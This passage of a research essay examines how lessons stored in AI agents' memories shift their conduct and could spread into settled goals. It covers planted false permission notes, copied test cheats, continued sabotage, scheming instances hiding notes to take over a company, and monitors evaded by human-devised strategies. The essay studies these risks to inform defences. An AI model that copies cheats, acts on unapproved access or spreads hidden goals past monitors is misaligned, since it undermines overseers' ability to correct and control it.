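The evidence on access is thinner. A survey, *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026), describes EAL-Bench, which tests whether false memories of permission can lead agents to act without it. An example would be a server agent with a false stored note that "the administrator has approved full access." This note is more dangerous than the advice to ask, because an agent relying on it has no reason to make a request that someone could refuse.

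### Does the shift reach unlike tasks?

Most of these experiments tested agents on tasks similar to those that produced the memory. Zhao's team tested website experience on harmful browser and website tasks, and household experience on harmful household tasks, but never tested either kind of experience on the other kind of task. Mao's experiments used new tasks with different files but the same family of tools. The clearest transfer to a different kind of task is in Shao's first experiment, where strategies for fixing bugs weakened refusals to write malicious code, though both tasks involve programming. The evidence in the previous section shows broader transfer, since notes from coding chores led agents to skip confirmation before payments and in other everyday tasks.

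*Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) gave coding agents memories from other areas of programming. GPT-5 then labeled how the memories had helped in tasks that the agents had failed without them. They mostly helped with general working habits, such as making small edits, writing tests when none exist, and expecting trouble with the software environment. Specific algorithms accounted for only 5.5% of the gains. The administrator note is also general working advice, so it would probably transfer better than most lessons.

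A stored lesson affects conduct only when a relevant situation arises. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes an agent whose skills, written after failures on 16 tasks, raised its success on 86 new tasks by 9 to 17 points. It used these skills in at least 78 of the 86. In a set of airline tasks where the same kinds of failure no longer occurred, the agent opened its skills less often and showed no clear gain. By this reasoning, a habit of seeking access would appear wherever permissions come up, as they do in much computer work, but not elsewhere.

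### How long the shift lasts

In Zhao's experiments with a growing library, the agents became less safe soon after they began storing lessons. Their unsafe rates then levelled off, and none of the seven models returned to its starting rate. In the longest run, which used only Qwen3-32B, the unsafe rate rose from about 52% to just over 55% over more than 800 steps of harmless web tasks. Chance could explain a three-point difference on 657 cases, but the rate stayed above its starting level throughout the run.

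This persistence weakens the argument that agents lose their lessons as libraries grow. The harness always retrieved three lessons, however many it had stored, and nearly all of them had the same message about getting on with the task, so it didn't matter much which three the agent received.

Unsafe steps also survived some rewriting in Mao's experiments, where agents updated their skills six times in each sequence. When harmless and malicious tasks shared the same updates, the harm rate in the new session stayed within 2.5 points of the rate with separate updates. The agent revised the useful parts of the skill but left the unsafe step in place. No experiment has followed such a step through the hundreds of revisions that ruined the household lessons described earlier.

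Mao's agents were safe on the same requests when they had no skills, and Shao's were safe without their histories, so a developer can undo such a shift by deleting the entries responsible. But the developer has to know which entries to delete, and deleting a few would not help much if almost every lesson contributes a little, as in Zhao's experiments.

### Instructions, refusals and newer models

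As a simple countermeasure, Shao's team instructed agents to treat memories as references and decide independently. The coding agent's refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, and the share of harmful requests it carried out fell from 20.6% to 13.1%. In the cases with misleading feedback, the average unsafe rate fell from 71.8% to 51.4%. The instruction restored only about a quarter of the coding agent's lost refusals, so the shift in conduct is somewhat resistant to correction, although the instruction was a general warning and not an objection to a specific action.

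In MemEvoBench, safety instructions lowered the average unsafe rate in the first round of advice cases from 76.2% to 55.5% but did little in the workflow cases. A tool for correcting memories worked better. Gemini 2.5 Pro's first-round unsafe rate on advice cases fell from 67% to 19%, though agents with the tool could also search the web, which probably helped them spot bad advice.

Mao and colleagues changed the library itself. Their system deletes or narrows unsafe passages when the agent writes a skill, and retires skills that later lead to harm. On two combinations, it cut harm in the new session from 21.3% to 4.0%, but it also cut success on that session's harmless tasks from 53.3% to 40.7%. A version designed to preserve useful steps more carefully kept harm at 5.3% and success at 52.0%.

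GPT-5.5 almost never copied cheats in the shared-memory experiment, but it did so more often in a test where agents got a second try. Hu and colleagues showed agents the cheating solutions and, when an agent failed a problem, returned the error messages. After seeing the added-file cheat or Gemini's version, GPT-5.5 cheated on 14% to 30% of the problems it had first failed. These rates are uncertain because GPT-5.5 failed few problems at first. They still suggest that an agent may follow an example it had ignored once its honest attempt fails, which is also when agents tend to look for wider access.

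The experiments differ in how recent their models are. Shao's, Zhao's, Xie's and Tang's used models from 2024 and 2025, with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the strongest. Mao's team ran all four of its agents, including Claude Code and Codex, on MiniMax-M2.7, so the results are weak evidence of how those products behave with their usual models. Only the cheating experiments include models as recent as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5.

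Newer models are not reliably safer. Claude Opus 5 copied fewer cheats than Opus 4.7, but the older Sonnet 4.6 copied almost none. Opus 4.7 cheated in 51.5% of solutions after seeing three examples and 84.9% after seeing ten, while Opus 5 stayed between 15% and 17%. The Opus 5 result is encouraging, but it covers only one model and one kind of misconduct. None of these studies repeated the refusal experiments, where harmless experience did the most damage, on a leading model from 2026.

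## Could a lesson spread through memory until it becomes a settled goal?

A lesson could in principle spread through memory until it became a settled goal, but none of the cases observed so far clearly shows this happening. A settled goal is an aim that an agent pursues across many tasks without being asked and acts to preserve. An agent can habitually ask for administrator rights without acting to preserve that habit. Seth Herd and Alex Mallen have each explained how memory might turn such a habit into a settled goal, Herd through what agents come to believe and Mallen through what they pass on to later sessions.

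### New beliefs, same values

*LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (Herd, 2025) compares a model without memory to a person with severe amnesia, who can follow written instructions but never learns the common errors and odd cases of a job. Companies will pay for agents that do learn them. In April 2025, Herd thought agents were still too incompetent to manage their own memories. That is less of an obstacle now that coding agents write their own notes.

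Most of what an agent learns only helps it do the same things better, but some beliefs change which things it does. Herd's example is a child who finds out that meat comes from killing animals and becomes a vegetarian. The child already cared about animals, and the new fact extended that concern to food. An agent trained to be helpful, harmless and honest toward people could likewise store the conclusion that "people" includes some animals or AI systems, and its trained values would then apply to them too.

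On this route, a lesson does not have to outweigh a trained aversion. Suppose the server agent's library comes to include the claim that stalled tasks harm customers. The agent's trained concern about harm would then favor securing access early.

Herd also thinks an agent that reflects on its memories may make its beliefs and values more consistent, which Herd calls "value crystallization". This could end in reflective stability, a state in which further reflection no longer changes the values. Herd thinks the result could be good or bad and might depend on the order of the agent's experiences. A model would presumably do this by rewriting its notes, which in tests usually makes them worse. But rewriting also makes some notes broader, which brings them closer to values.

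Herd's evidence is thin, as Herd acknowledges. Some ChatGPT users reported a persona named "Nova" that claimed to be self-aware and to want to survive. Other people let models talk to one another at length and saw them gradually start making radical statements, including plans for a revolution. Herd notes that a long conversation may produce such shifts without lasting memory. In the comments on Herd's essay, the writer gwern concluded that ChatGPT's memory works by retrieval, because ChatGPT either has information from another session or doesn't, and draws on only a few sessions at a time. If so, any effect memory had on the Nova persona came from saved text, and deleting that text would remove the effect.

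### Goals that prompt their own copying

In *What if memes are common in highly capable minds?*, Kokotajlo (2020) asked whether memes, ideas that spread by copying, might come to matter inside AI systems. Daniel Filan replied that memes need a population to spread in. Sessions that share memory form such a population, because each can read what earlier sessions wrote and leave something for later ones.

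*The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* (Mallen, 2025) considers a model that behaves well after training, or only rarely schemes (secretly pursues its own goals). In the example, one instance (a single running copy of the model) dislikes how the company handles AI welfare. It usually does something trivial about this, but occasionally it writes a striking note for later instances in a form of memory that people can't read. Over time, the concern could grow strong enough to motivate taking power over the company, for instance by secretly corrupting future models' training data.

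The general argument is that an instance with a long-term goal of gaining influence has a reason to make later instances share that goal, since they can then work toward it too. An instance that only wants to finish today's task has no such reason, so long-term goals would be copied more, even if they were rare at first. The administrator note would not spread this way, because asking for rights gives the agent no reason to write the note again. That would change if the agent began to treat access as something to build up over months and left notes to help later sessions do so.

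Whether such a note takes off depends on how many new copies each copy produces before someone deletes or rewrites it. A simple formula illustrates this:

R = n × q × f

Here n is the number of sessions in which a copy is available, q is the chance that a session retrieves it, and f is the chance that an agent that reads it writes a new copy somewhere else. Take n = 20, f = 0.1 and q = 0.28, which is about the share of needed skills that agents opened when 1,000 irrelevant skills were also installed. R is then 0.56, and 100 copies shrink to about 6 in five generations. If the harness loads the note into every session, q is 1, R is 2, and 100 copies grow to 3,200 in the same time. The values of n and f are guesses, but the number of copies tends to shrink when R is below 1 and grow when it is above 1. Poor retrieval can therefore stop a note from spreading, and a developer who improves retrieval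 for ordinary reasons could cause the same note to spread.

Mallen makes the stronger claim in Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* (2026) that spread during deployment is the most plausible near-term route to a model that consistently works against its developers. A model that schemed from the start would have to get past most of its training and testing, but a goal that first appears in deployment might never come up in a test, particularly if only an ambitious real task brings it out. It is also impractical for testers to simulate the months of accumulated notes that might lead up to it. Mallen still considers the outcome quite unlikely with current models, because they plan poorly over long periods and are not good at going unnoticed.

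### Why selection among notes may be too weak

On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on Mallen's 2025 post compared memory with reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model's successful attempts, since both produce variations and keep some of them. The commenter expected selection among text notes to be less intense and more benign. Whatever makes it easy for a model to arrive at a scheming note would probably also make it easy to arrive at scheming in training. So if intense training has not produced a power-seeking model, milder selection among its notes probably won't either.

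The commenter conceded that this argument is weaker if a developer works hard against scheming during training and does nothing about it afterward. The argument also implies that the first tendencies to spread will be ones already seen in training, such as sloppy work and cheating on tests. The best evidence of transmission through shared memory does involve cheating on programming tests, but the researchers planted the cheats.

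Mallen replied that ambitious goals need not come from selection and could come instead from an especially ambitious task or from an agent's reflection on what it wants. The commenter then asked why such a goal would survive competition with simpler motives, such as doing whatever scores well today.

### Many short rounds or a few long ones

The answer depends on a trade-off between the number of rounds of selection and the length of each. A memory system can judge a note by its results after one day or after six months, but it can make far fewer six-month judgments in any given period. The commenter estimated the danger of long-term goals as roughly the product of how hard a process selects and how long a stretch of conduct it judges, and saw no strong reason for that product to be larger in deployment than in training.

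Suppose a certain kind of note makes up 0.1% of a library, and each round of selection raises its odds by 5%. After r rounds,

odds = (1/999) × 1.05^r

The table shows what happens over 180 days if the system judges notes at different intervals.

| Interval between judgments | Rounds in 180 days | Increase in odds | Final share of library |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 180 | about 6,500-fold | 87% |
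| 1 week | about 26 | 3.6-fold | 0.35% |
| 180 days | 1 | 1.05-fold | 0.105% |

A note that brings a benefit within a day comes to dominate the library, while one that takes six months barely spreads. To keep up, the slower note would need to multiply its odds by about 6,500 in its single round. It could also survive by recommending whatever scores well now while keeping its long-term aim, but the commenter thought this as unnatural as a model pretending to be well behaved throughout training.

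The calculation doesn't account for parallel deployment. Another commenter pointed out that running many such processes at once makes it more likely that one goes wrong. If each of 1,000 separate libraries had a 0.1% chance of developing a dangerous goal, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Parallel runs give the goal more chances to arise, but they don't give any single library more rounds. A goal that arose in one library would still have to spread to the others.

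The table also assumes that a note survives only because of its results. In Mallen's account, the agent deliberately copies the note as soon as it holds the goal, without waiting six months for a payoff. The commenter allowed that the dynamics might differ if memories can spread outside scored rounds. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether agents can write to memory that nobody scores. They often can, since a coding agent's notes to itself usually enter its library untested.

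### Work that outlasts the session

Mallen's main answer was that deployment gives a model more reason to think about the future. In training, almost nothing an agent does affects the world after the episode (the stretch of activity that the reward covers), whereas in deployment its work stays in use and later instances can continue or undo it.

Mallen gives the example of an agent whose task is to make progress on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that are hard for people to check. The agent notices a way to cheat on the measure of progress. If it works honestly, the next update may favor a version that cheats, and the project will suffer. An agent that wants the project to succeed then has a reason to protect its current aims from the update, perhaps by hiding them.

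The commenter objected that selection depends on the period over which conduct is judged, and that whether files remain afterward matters little. Mallen replied that the claim was about how models reason, not how selection works. The commenter then agreed that thinking about long-term consequences is more natural in deployment, but still expected notes to be a more benign source of change than training.

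Mallen also suggested that a long-term motive might be the first to exploit memory. A model that has learned to chase scores may want only a high score on the current task and may do nothing to make its notes last. Seeing that lasting notes bring influence takes long-term reasoning, which a schemer would do but a score-chaser might not. Mallen held this view only weakly, and the commenter thought the same reasoning applied equally to training.

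Mallen also expects that continual learning, in which a model keeps learning on the job as people do, will eventually arrive and bring strong selection back into deployment. An agent that knew an update would affect its own ongoing project would have an obvious reason to behave well just for the sake of the update. This may be right, but if the learning changes the model's weights, the argument no longer concerns stored lessons.

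### What depends on memory being text

Finally, the commenter argued that as long as the weights remain those of a model like Claude or GPT, it is very hard to find any text that would make the model scheme. The commenter doubted that even a deliberate search, far more adversarial than ordinary note-taking, would find such text for the models of 2025.

Notes from coding chores later led Claude Sonnet 4.6 to skip precautions in most runs, so a few sentences can change the behavior of a model with fixed weights more than this argument might suggest. But those notes recorded something a user had asked for. A note that caused scheming would have to make the model keep hiding what it was doing across tasks, which is much harder.

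Mallen and the commenter both expected other forms of memory to change the answer. A harness could store activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes internally, and feed them back later. A company could update the model's weights every few days using recent work. The table shows how the arguments on both sides apply to each kind of memory.

| Argument | Text notes | Stored activations | Weight updates |
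|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights make scheming hard to induce | Holds | Uncertain | Fails, since the weights change |
| People and monitors can read what spreads | Mostly holds | Fails without special tools | Fails without special tools |
| Notes that pay off quickly beat patient ones | Holds where results decide what stays | Same | Same |
| Long-term goals prompt their own copying | Holds if the agent can write to memory | Same | Holds only if the agent can influence its own training |

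The last entry is based on a footnote in Redwood Research's copy of the 2025 post. If people decide which behavior to reward, an agent could write a message into the weights only if it were already gaming its training, and perhaps coordinating with other instances.

Mallen raises the possibility that a model could pick up a tendency even from text that contains no obvious sign of it. In current models, Mallen expects any resulting serious misconduct to be noticeable, though its cause might not be.

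### What company risk reports conclude

Anthropic discussed spread during deployment in its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it was using widely inside the company. The report considers a case in which something in an unusual situation makes one instance misbehave. That instance could do serious harm through many small actions only if it strongly influenced what later instances read, or if the same trigger appeared in many of their contexts. A shared library gives an instance that kind of influence over what later instances read.

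An instance trying to spread its goals to others could change shared code, send internal messages or ask a user to post something. Anthropic is reassured mostly because these channels all carry text, and automatic monitors or employees see much of it. If a large piece of suspicious text reached hundreds of instances over a few days, someone would probably notice it. Early attempts would probably fail or be easy to spot, and would alert staff in either case. Anthropic accepts that models could use text that people can't interpret, or channels that nobody monitors. It considers the remaining risk low because current models are poor at writing coded messages and rarely plan that carefully.

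The monitors have gaps. A staff member of METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks trying to evade them. The best human-devised strategy escaped detection nearly every time, although the monitor caught 14 of 15 model-written attacks. Anthropic considers it unlikely that Mythos Preview would find the successful strategy unaided.

This defense works best against text that looks strange, but a reviewer who found the administrator note in a hundred libraries would see ordinary advice about avoiding delays. Anthropic's argument applies much better to secret plans than to a gradual build-up of reasonable requests for access.

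Anthropic also tested its methods on a model it had deliberately trained to introduce flaws into code, but only after the model had worked in several contexts with the same memory file. The alignment audit, the company's search for bad behavior before release, missed the problem, but monitoring the model's actual work detected it. The result supports Mallen's claim that testing before release can miss conduct that depends on accumulated memory. It doesn't show that such conduct arises naturally, because Anthropic trained the model to behave this way.

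In another test in the report, an outside partner gave an early version of Mythos Preview a record of AI research that already contained small acts of sabotage. The model was more than twice as likely as Claude Opus 4.6 to continue the sabotage. Anthropic points out that the record was artificial. Still, a model that continues what it finds in a record can pass misconduct along without any goal of spreading it.

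Mallen largely agreed with Anthropic's assessment of the present risk but objected that the later parts of the report, including its overall conclusions, never return to spread during deployment. Mallen also expected past deployments without trouble to become less reassuring as models get better at planning and hacking, and noted that misaligned agents might make an attempt only when they had a good chance of succeeding. Mallen reported that the corresponding documents for Gemini 3.1, Grok 4.1, GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark did not discuss spread during deployment, although Meta's did assess the overall risk of losing control.

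*Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) lists three main threat models in Anthropic's next report, from August 2026: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Spread through memory would fall under the first. The report also described a lapse in oversight, which Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists as an instance in which unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources and nobody monitored them. The April argument relies on monitors or employees seeing what instances write, so it doesn't cover such agents. One channel in that argument is shared code, and Claude writes a "large majority" of the code that goes into Anthropic's production codebases, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

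### Cases from deployment

The most prominent case Mallen cites is Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, which for a time often called itself "MechaHitler". Mallen treats this as a stray character trait that spread through the internet during deployment. That would mean instances picked up the persona from public posts, presumably including Grok's own.

Mallen's post doesn't establish that the persona spread this way. A change to the bot's standing instructions could have affected all its replies at once, and users could have prompted for the name after it became notorious. One way to tell would be to check whether Grok used the name mainly after reading posts that contained it. Even on Mallen's reading, the persona spread through public posts, not through lessons that an agent had drawn from its own tasks. The persona was also obvious, so the episode is a poor model for a hidden goal.

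The other cases are even weaker evidence. Mallen mentions that Ryan Greenblatt, a colleague, has sometimes seen milder versions of this behavior when working with Claude, but gives no details. Anthropic separately assessed incidents in which Claude models took offensive actions during cybersecurity exercises. Each incident involved one instance, which kept trying to solve its exercise and never tried to coordinate with other agents. This fits the view that current misconduct comes mostly from pressure to complete the task at hand. But an agent in such an exercise probably has little opportunity to influence later instances, so the lack of spread there is weak evidence about agents that share a library.

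None of these cases involves an agent that kept one library through weeks of ordinary work. Researchers studying such an agent would save the library at regular intervals, record which notes each session read, and trace which ones later sessions copied, broadened or dropped. The study would also supply the missing values in the copying formula. Herd suggested in 2025 that researchers could begin in simulated text worlds, where an agent can form new beliefs even if it isn't competent enough for real work.
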